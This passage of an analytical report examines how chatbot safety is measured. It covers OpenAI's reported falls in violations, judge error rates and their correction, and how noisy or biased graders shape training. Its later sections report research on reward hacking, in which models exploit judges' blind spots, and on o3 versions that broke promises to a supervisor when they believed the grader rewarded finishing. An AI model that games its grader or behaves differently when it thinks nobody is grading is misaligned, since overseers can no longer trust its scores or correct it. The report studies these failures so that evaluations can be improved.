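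Their framework separates raters' real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing raters to choose one verdict. It doesn't settle disputes between experts who each consider only their own verdict reasonable. If the stricter clinician in Afrasyab's study thought that advising before clarifying was never acceptable, asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

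Accepting both verdicts on arguable responses also leaves the overall rate of harm undecided. The cautious judge in the example labels 40% of responses unsafe. A judge that was equally accurate on the clear cases but labeled all the arguable ones safe would label only 20% unsafe, and the experts would consider all of its verdicts reasonable too. Guerdan and colleagues therefore have the developer decide how likely raters must be to choose a label before an item counts as positive, and they describe this threshold as a policy decision.

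## What does a reported fall in violations show?

Developers commonly report that a new model breaks safety rules less often than the old one. The comparison is fair only if the prompts, the standard and the judge's errors stay the same. In October 2025, OpenAI published three sets of figures for one ChatGPT update, and the size of the improvement differed considerably between them.

### Three measurements of one update

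OpenAI estimated how often the updated GPT-5 fell short in real conversations, had clinicians grade its responses to difficult prompts, and had automated graders score it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in real conversations | Fall according to clinicians (responses graded) | Automated compliance score | Fall in violations implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
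| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% (677) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

OpenAI reports the automated results as compliance rates, so the last column requires converting them to violation rates. If 27% of responses complied before the update and 92% complied after, violations fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. For suicide, a rise of only 14 points in compliance is a 61% fall in violations.

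The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. This makes the gap between the columns harder to explain, because comparison with an older model should have made the clinicians' figure larger. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 at its launch gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the update then removed 65% of the remainder, the total fall from GPT-4o would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39%. The launch version may have differed from the August version, which would change the 74% estimate, but the clinicians' figure should still have been the larger one.

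The prompts differed too. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Choosing prompts this way can produce an apparent fall even when the new model is no safer. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 20 of 100 prompts, with 10 failures in common. If a developer tests both models on only the 20 prompts that the old model failed, the new model fails 10 of them, and violations appear to fall by 50%. OpenAI doesn't say how much its selection favoured the new model. This effect can't account for most of the fall in every category, because for suicide the fall in real conversations (65%) was slightly larger than in the automated test (61%).

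Measuring real conversations avoids that problem but requires finding the relevant ones, which are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many of these messages. If a detector found 90% of them and wrongly selected one in 10,000 of the others, more than half of its selections would be wrong. If the share of wrong selections changed between August and October, the measured violation rate would change even if the model behaved the same.

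The graders also applied different standards. The clinicians decided whether a response was undesirable, while the automated scores and the estimates from real conversations relied on OpenAI's own written guides to ideal and undesired behaviour. OpenAI also used these guides to teach the model and track its performance. The falls of 61% to 94% therefore measure how much better the model followed the guides, and do not cover any harms the guides leave out.

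The clinicians provide a more independent check, but not a fully independent one. They came from a network whose members also wrote ideal responses and advised OpenAI on its approach. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the clinicians who judged responses also did this other work. It also doesn't say how it combined verdicts when clinicians disagreed, and it gives no confidence intervals. If half of the 677 responses came from each model and the clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, the approximate 95% interval for the 39% fall would be 23% to 51%. The upper limit is still well below 89%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 39% and 89%.

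### Scoring the same models again

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included new scores for the same August and October versions of GPT-5. Comparing these with the earlier scores shows how much the results depend on the test.

| Test | Violations, as scored in October | Violations, as scored in November |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% (down 90%) | 74.9% to 5.6% (down 93%) |
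| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% (down 95%) | 31.2% to 1.4% (down 96%) |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% (down 44%) | 14.2% to 5.7% (down 60%) |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7% (down 47%) | 10.7% to 10.7% (no change) |

The two largest falls remained, but the fall in the last row disappeared. The August model's starting rate for emotional reliance also dropped from 49.3% to 31.2%, although the model was the same. Anyone who thought those two scores came from different models would have reported a 37% fall in violations. OpenAI had warned in October that its new tests might change, but it doesn't explain why these scores did.

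When violations are rare, a small change in the compliance rate is a large relative change in the violation rate. On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant complied 88.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5. The violation rate doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Early measurements on real users suggested a slight improvement, but with low statistical confidence.

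OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a similar conflict. In simulated conversations about self-harm, where an artificial user reacts to the model's replies, 9.9% of the model's messages were violations, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with real users, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy. The simulations may have exposed a weakness that real users rarely encounter, or the experiments may not have been sensitive enough to detect it.

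OpenAI now warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It rescores some older models for each card, and those scores are a better basis for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and renames the main measure "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its responses. The tests also keep changing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a separate MentalHealthBench.

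Other reports omit the rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) states that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would cut violations by 75%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by 12.5%. If the 50% is a relative increase, at most two-thirds of responses were safe before the update, since the new rate can't exceed 100%.

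Neither this post nor the GPT-5.1 addendum gives a figure for agreement between experts. The October 2025 post does (71–77%), but it gives no error rate for the automated graders. The VERA-MH study of suicide risk reports both the clinicians' agreement and the share of high-harm behaviours that each judge missed. A reader needs both figures to work out how far a reported fall in violations could be from the real one.

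### A judge with steady errors

A judge can miss real violations (low sensitivity) or flag acceptable responses (low specificity), and the two errors affect a fall differently. Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity:

$$J = s + c - 1$$

where $s$ is sensitivity and $c$ is specificity. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags violations and acceptable responses equally often has a J of 0, so its flags carry no information.

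Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the true violation rate falls from 40% in the old version of a model to 10% in the new one. Out of 1,000 responses from the old version, the judge flags 320 of the 400 violations and 60 of the 600 acceptable responses, for a reported rate of 38%. Out of 1,000 from the new version, it flags 80 of the 100 violations and 90 of the 900 acceptable responses, for a reported rate of 17%. The reported rate therefore falls by about 55% in relative terms, when the true rate fell by 75%.

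In general, if the true violation rate is $V$, the share of responses that the judge flags is

$$F = sV + (1-c)(1-V) = (1-c) + JV$$

The $1-c$ term sets a floor on the reported rate, so this judge would still flag 10% of the new model's responses even if the model never broke a rule. The floor adds the same amount to both reported rates, which makes the relative fall look smaller. Missed violations alone don't have this effect. A judge that caught only half of the violations but never flagged an acceptable response would report 20% and then 5%, which is the correct fall of 75%.

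False alarms distort a reported fall more when violations are rare. If the true rate fell from 4% to 1%, the same judge would report a fall from 12.8% to 10.7%, a drop of only 16%. This is a reason to test models on difficult prompts, where violations are more common, although the resulting rate can't be applied to ordinary conversations.

If a judge's error rates stay constant and its J is above zero, the reported violation rate moves in the same direction as the true rate, and the reported relative fall is never larger than the true one. A developer could reasonably call the reported fall conservative if it has evidence that the error rates stayed constant.

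### When the errors change with the model

A new model may write differently or break the rules less obviously, and training may teach it to avoid the mistakes that a judge detects. Suppose the true violation rate falls only from 40% to 30%, while the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.5 and its specificity rises to 0.95 on the new model's responses. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 150 of the 300 violations and 35 of the 700 acceptable responses.

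| | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady errors: true violation rate | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Steady errors: reported rate | 38% | 17% | 55% |
| Changed errors: true violation rate | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Changed errors: reported rate | 38% | 18.5% | 51% |

The real improvement is three times as large in the first case as in the second, although the two reports are almost identical. If the new model had not improved, the judge whose errors changed would have reported a violation rate of 23%, a fall of about 40%.

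Developers do find judge errors that affect one model's score more than another's. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on a safety test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the apparent failures to problems with the grader. Those errors made the newer model look worse. A developer may be less likely to check for errors that make a new model look better, since a good score gives it less reason to investigate.

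*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit published in March, compared safety judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests from four open models. In the main test, which used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and depended on which model had written the response. On the same type of request, one judge was right about 45% of the responses from one model and 58% of those from another. In a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so the judge's J was about −0.10 for the first model and 0.16 for the second.

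The audit's near-chance result doesn't apply to safety judging in general, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose the first judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses and the other 900 are obvious refusals. A second judge that is right about 57% of the flagged responses and all the refusals is 96% accurate overall. The sample also favours responses that an automated judge classifies as harmful, so judges that share the first one's mistakes will do badly on it. Nobody labelled the responses the first judge had passed, so the audit can't show how much harm that judge missed. The variation between models is more useful for before-and-after comparisons, although the audit compared different models instead of two versions of one.

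We can calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be for its errors to explain OpenAI's automated results if we assume that the graders were right about the August model and never wrongly flagged a response from the updated model. The second assumption is the least favourable to OpenAI, because any false alarms would mean that the updated model's true violation rate was lower.

| Area | Reported violations | Fall if graders caught only 60% of the new model's violations | Share they would have to catch for there to be no real fall |
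|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 82% | 11% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 35% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 90% | 6% |

The judges in the VERA-MH study caught 77% to 85% of high-harm behaviours. A sensitivity of 6% or 11% would be far lower, so missed violations are very unlikely to explain the falls in the first and last rows. The size of the fall for suicide is much less certain, which fits with one of the self-harm results disappearing when OpenAI scored the models again. The calculation covers only missed violations, not the selection of prompts or the content of the guides.

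### Correcting the rates

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for $F$ can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$V = \frac{F + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the judge with steady errors, the old model's corrected rate is (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 40%, and the new model's is 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%. The correction recovers the 75% fall exactly.

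The correction also works when the error rates change, but only with the right rates for each model. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95, the new model's reported 18.5% becomes 0.135 / 0.45, or 30%. With the old model's error rates, it would become 0.085 / 0.70, or 12%. The "corrected" fall would then be 70%, which is further from the true 25% than the uncorrected 51%.

Developers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both this sample and the test itself. They treat a correct response as the positive case, so their sensitivity is what this report calls specificity, and their specificity is what it calls sensitivity.

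The calibration sample can matter more than the size of the test. When both models share the same error rates, sensitivity cancels out of the relative fall:

$$\text{fall} = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{F_1 - (1-c)}$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the reported rates for the old and new models. In the first example, this is 0.21 / 0.28, or 75%. Now suppose the developer estimated specificity from 100 acceptable responses, of which the judge wrongly flagged 10. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would be roughly 5.5% to 17.4%. At the lower end the true fall would be 65%. At the upper end, false alarms would account for every response that the judge flagged from the new model, and violations would have disappeared. Judging a million more responses automatically wouldn't narrow that range.

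Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated win rates for six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes for calibration. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points.

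They also asked whether a developer would get a better estimate of the rate by using the human labels alone, without the judge. With a very large calibration set and equal sensitivity and specificity, the corrected judge can be more precise only if both are at least about 85%. That threshold applies when half the responses are correct, and it is higher at other rates. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. For a contested safety question, a few hundred expert labels might therefore give a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct a mediocre judge.

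Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's violation rate on the full set of responses and subtracts the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate in the calibration set. If the judge flags 17% of all responses, and its rate in the calibration set is seven points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 10%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. However, prediction-powered inference requires the calibration set to resemble the responses under test, so a developer needs new labels for each model. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the calibration set to have a different share of violations, as long as the judge's false positive and false negative rates are the same in both sets.

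### A correction that made things worse

Reusing one set of labels for several models saves expert time, which is expensive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers, so the results could be compared with the truth. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two LLM judges marked both models' answers.

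| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

The wrong model was already ahead in the raw scores, and the shared correction made the error much larger. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so the result looked statistically significant. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction ignored that difference and divided by J, which magnifies any error when J is small.

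Separate labels helped but did not fully solve the problem. A version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts how much weight the judge gets put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. The Rogan-Gladen correction with separate error rates gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 for Mistral Large, which is too wide to be useful.

Fiedler therefore recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, the difference in J between the models, and confidence intervals for all of them. A clear difference in J is a reason not to use the same correction for both models, but the lack of one doesn't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, and the interval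 for that gap excluded zero.

These were exam questions, not safety tests, and Fiedler compared two unrelated models. Two versions of the same chatbot may be more alike, but safety training is meant to change how a model responds, so a developer can't assume that the judge's errors stayed the same. OpenAI published none of the recommended error rates in its October 2025 post or the accompanying addendum.

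### Whose labels are the true ones?

Fiedler's questions had undisputed answers. All the corrections need labels that are similarly undisputed, and Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Experts often disagree about chatbot safety, so the corrected fall in violations depends on whose labels the developer uses.

If experts make random mistakes, even a perfect correction can only recover the rate the experts would have reported. When true violations fall from 40% to 10%, an expert who is right 85% of the time about both violations and acceptable responses reports a fall from 43% to 22%. That is a fall of 49% instead of 75%. Mistakes like these may be one reason why OpenAI's clinicians found smaller falls than its automated graders did. The graders may instead have overlooked faults in the new model that the clinicians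 noticed. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Conflicting standards are a separate problem. Of the two hypothetical clinicians who disagreed about the reply to "I just want everything to stop," the first counts a reply as a violation only if it could encourage or help self-harm. The second also counts replies that fail to ask about suicidal thoughts. In this example, a developer tests 1,000 replies from each model, and the LLM judge treats each type of reply the same way whichever model wrote it.

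| Type of reply | Old model | New model | Share the judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could encourage or help self-harm | 200 | 50 | 90% |
| Harmless, but doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Acceptable to both clinicians | 600 | 650 | 4% |

The judge flags 284 of the old model's replies and 191 of the new model's. The developer can then recompute this fall under each clinician's standard.

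| Standard | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, uncorrected | 28.4% | 19.1% | 33% |
| First clinician | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Second clinician | 40% | 35% | 12.5% |

The judge's error rates also depend on which clinician's standard is used. Its sensitivity is 90% for both models by the first clinician's standard. By the second's, it falls from 65% on the old model to 47% on the new one, because more of the new model's violations are of the type that the judge usually misses. Applying the old model's figure to the new model would therefore overestimate the judge's sensitivity by 18 percentage points under the second clinician's standard.

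To recompute the fall, the developer must keep each expert's labels, not just the majority verdict, and collect labels for both models. If a single clinician grades too few responses to give a precise figure, the developer could group clinicians who apply the same standard, or have several clinicians grade the same few hundred responses. If the falls are similar under every standard, the disagreement matters little for the claim. If they differ as much as in the example, the developer can report a fall of between 12.5% and 75% and explain what each figure counts.

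Sometimes violations will even rise under one clinician's standard and fall under the other's. If 400 of the new model's replies had failed to ask about suicidal thoughts, instead of 300, violations would still have fallen by 75% under the first clinician's standard but risen from 40% to 45% under the second's. The rate measured by the judge would have fallen from 28.4% to 22.7%.

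## What does a model learn from contested safety labels?

Developers use safety grades to test models and to train them. Wrong grades therefore distort published test results and can also change what a chatbot tells its users.

### From a label to a chatbot's behaviour

The simplest use of the labels is to train a safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, which is a separate model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. A developer can use it to block a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. If graders call a certain kind of reply unsafe 60% of the time, a classifier trained on their individual labels will learn to give such replies a 60% chance of being unsafe. Whether users see them then depends on the cut-off the developer sets.

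Raters score responses or choose the better of two, and a reward model learns to predict their verdicts. The developer then trains a chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model grades far more responses than the raters read, so it applies their habits of judgment to new cases.

The developer can also have an LLM judge score each response against a rubric. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the chatbot writes several responses to the same prompt and the judge scores them all. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

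### Why random mistakes do less damage

Suppose a judge gives 1 point to responses it passes and 0 to those it flags, and its mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give a formula for the average score of a response. With sensitivity $s$ and Youden's J as before, it is

$$\text{expected score} = (1-s) + J\,t$$

where $t$ is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for a violation. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 gives acceptable responses 0.9 on average and violations 0.2. The constant $1-s$ makes no difference to training, because GRPO only compares responses with each other. What matters is the gap of 0.7, which is J.

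As long as J is positive, acceptable responses score higher on average. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.7 still gives acceptable responses an average score of 0.7, against 0.5 for unacceptable ones, but it would have to grade more than 20 times as many responses to show the difference as clearly. By the same reasoning, a clinician who is right 85% of the time has a J of 0.7 and, if the mistakes were random, could be a useful source of training labels.

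In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write Python programs. They ran automated tests on each program, then reversed some of the verdicts at random before using them as rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
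| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was clearly positive and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues predict from a mathematical analysis that noise only slows learning, so a model trained with noisy rewards should eventually catch up. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind.

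The prediction also fails if the developer penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, a common precaution. The model then stops changing where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty. Noisy rewards have a weaker effect, so the model improves less, however long training lasts.

With J at 0.3, passing wrong programs did more damage than failing correct ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are especially dangerous, but their formula implies that this depends on how good the model already is. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, so a given J has more effect when most scores are the same. When 87% of programs are wrong, a checker that never passes a wrong program gives nearly all of them 0. By their formula, the model then learns more than twice as fast as it would with a checker that never fails a correct program. If only 10% of responses were bad,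 the second kind of checker would have the advantage. Developers of a mostly safe chatbot therefore can't assume that random false passes do more damage than random false failures.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty automated rewards and found more evidence that training tolerates random error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4. In another study, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

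The tolerance may also be overstated. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 when trained with correct ones. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. These figures are weak evidence of how much error safety training would tolerate.

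### Mistakes that the model can learn to exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, but if the judge always passes a certain kind of bad response, training makes that kind more common.

Suppose a judge passes any harmful reply that ends with a crisis line number, fails all other harmful replies, and fails one in ten acceptable replies at random.

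| Type of reply | Share before training | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful, without a crisis line | 9.5% | 0% |
| Harmful, with a crisis line | 0.5% | 100% |

The judge catches 95% of harmful replies, and its J is 0.85, higher than that of the judge with random errors. But harmful replies with a crisis line have the highest average score. Training would first remove the other harmful replies and could then slowly replace acceptable replies with harmful ones that include a crisis line. By then the judge would miss every violation and its J would be −0.1, a failure that could not have been predicted from its J before training.

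Experiments show the same effect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another, a judge accepted phrases that only sounded like the start of an argument, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

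A model can exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes produces responses that trigger that weakness. When researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. Testing a judge on responses the model produced before training can therefore miss the errors that will matter most.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

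In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked for this problem in medical and scientific answers. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. They did not use the panel in training.

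Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Training judge | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

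The share of wrong credits could have risen even if the model wasn't exploiting the weak judge. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 64 new criteria in every period, while the number of new criteria that the model learns to meet falls from 100 to 35. The share of wrong credits would rise from 39% to 65% because the model was running out of real improvements.

The stronger evidence is that the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, but two larger models showed the same pattern with the weak medical judge.

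About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion. In a safety rubric, a judge might credit a reply for "asks about suicidal thoughts and gives a crisis number" when the reply gives only the number. In another third, the judge credited something the response didn't state or support. In the rest, the judge accepted a point that was related to the criterion but different from it. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

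Using a better judge in training could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel compared the model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
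| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Overall quality still fell with the strong judge, but by less than half as much as with the weak judge. The panel's preferences without the rubric are also LLM judgments, so they don't establish that clinicians would prefer the original answers.

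A safety rubric could have the same fault if it gives points for disclaimers, referrals and crisis numbers but takes none away for a cold or evasive reply. A chatbot can then score well by adding standard warnings to every reply.

### Learning to side with the grader

A model might also learn to predict what its grader rewards and do that, even when its developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that acts to please the grader and one that acts to do the right thing behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

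Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

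| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed a similar change. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless coding style choices, although the trend was weak or mixed on some tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' behaviour changed much less during training, so later versions are unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents.

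These were unfinished models with artificial beliefs, so the percentages don't apply to chatbots in public use. But the results suggest a risk in training on contested labels. A reward-seeking chatbot might adopt whichever safety standard it thought the current grader held, and its high scores wouldn't show how it would behave when it thought nobody was grading.

### When raters hold different standards

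If experts disagree about what is safe, correcting a judge's errors cannot settle whose standard the chatbot should learn. In the dispute over boundaries that Jafari and colleagues found, one psychiatrist nearly always gave a 2 where another gave a 4. The usual remedy is to average the scores, but a 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice presented as neutral statistics, and that the result may not match any coherent approach to care.

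Averaging can reasonably be defended as a fair compromise because it gives each expert the same formal weight and nobody has to decide whose clinical philosophy is correct. It also reflects how strongly experts feel, so one who sees a serious danger can lower a score that a majority vote would leave unchanged.

Training favours the response with the highest average score, so an average of 3 does not mean that the chatbot will learn mediocre behaviour. The highest-scoring response may satisfy both experts. For example, if one mainly wants a referral to professional help and the other mainly wants a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, a response that includes both could score well with each.

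| Reply | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Reminder only | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Referral and reminder | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Averaging works well here because the two standards are compatible. It is harder to defend when they conflict directly, as they do over whether to question a delusion. If one expert gives a 5 to a reply that questions the delusion and a 1 to a reply that doesn't, and the other expert does the opposite, both replies average 3. A vague reply that both experts score 3.5 would rank above both. That reply might be a sensible compromise or an evasion that helps nobody, and the average doesn't show which.

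Giving reviewers equal weight in the average also doesn't guarantee them equal influence. The stricter psychiatrist gave nearly every response a 2, and averaging a constant 2 with a colleague's 3s, 4s and 5s gives 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which ranks those responses exactly as the colleague did. The stricter psychiatrist would influence training only through the few responses they scored differently. Averaging is also fair only to the people whose scores it includes, and Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and carers may have different views from psychiatrists.

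Some disagreements hardly affect training because they don't change which response scores higher. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used three additional LLM judges to re-grade 2,400 responses. Kappa for whether an answer was faithful was only 0.38 across the four judges, but the preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. LLM judges tend to share errors, so experts with different standards might reverse more pairs.

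### Alternatives to averaging

Suppose seven clinicians give a reply a 4 and five give it a 2. Developers could turn those scores into training data in several ways.

| Method | What the model learns to predict for this reply |
|---|---|
| Average | 3.2 |
| One declared standard | 4 or 2, depending on the standard |
| Majority vote | 4 |
| Spread of ratings | A 58% chance of a 4 and a 42% chance of a 2 |
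| A model of each rater | Each clinician's own score |

A single declared standard is the easiest to check, because everyone can see what the chatbot should do and what counts as an error by the judge. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start grading, so that a crisis service, for example, could use grades from clinicians whose approach suits its work. But choosing one standard disadvantages some users. Strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may leave users confused about what a chatbot can do for them.

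Developers who don't declare a safety standard still set one by choosing their graders. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of LLM graders gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Replacing one grader with another could therefore change thousands of training labels without anyone deciding to change the policy.

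Majority vote works well if raters share a standard and make independent mistakes. If they don't share one, it discards the minority's view, and a small panel may not represent the majority consistently. When 60% of clinicians hold one standard and 40% another, a random panel of three sides with the minority about 35% of the time. If a different panel labels each response, the chatbot learns from contradictory labels for similar responses. A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of ratings of cyberbullying severity, found that two models can match the majority label equally often but differ greatly in how well they match the full range of ratings.

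Predicting the spread of ratings preserves information about how reviewers disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. It matched the pattern of human ratings better than a single predicted score did. In the same study, ratings often formed separate clusters instead of scattering around an average, which is what conflicting standards would produce. Developers can train a model on the spread by giving it the proportion of raters who chose each label or by showing it individual raters' labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two methods.

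A predicted spread of ratings helps developers decide when to involve a person, and Jafari and colleagues recommend using disagreement this way. But reinforcement learning usually needs one number per response, so the developer still has to turn the spread into a score. A reply rated 5, 5 and 1 scores higher than one rated 3, 3 and 4 if the developer averages the ratings, but lower if the developer uses the lowest rating. Using the lowest rating protects against a danger that only one expert has noticed, but it also lets the strictest expert overrule the others.

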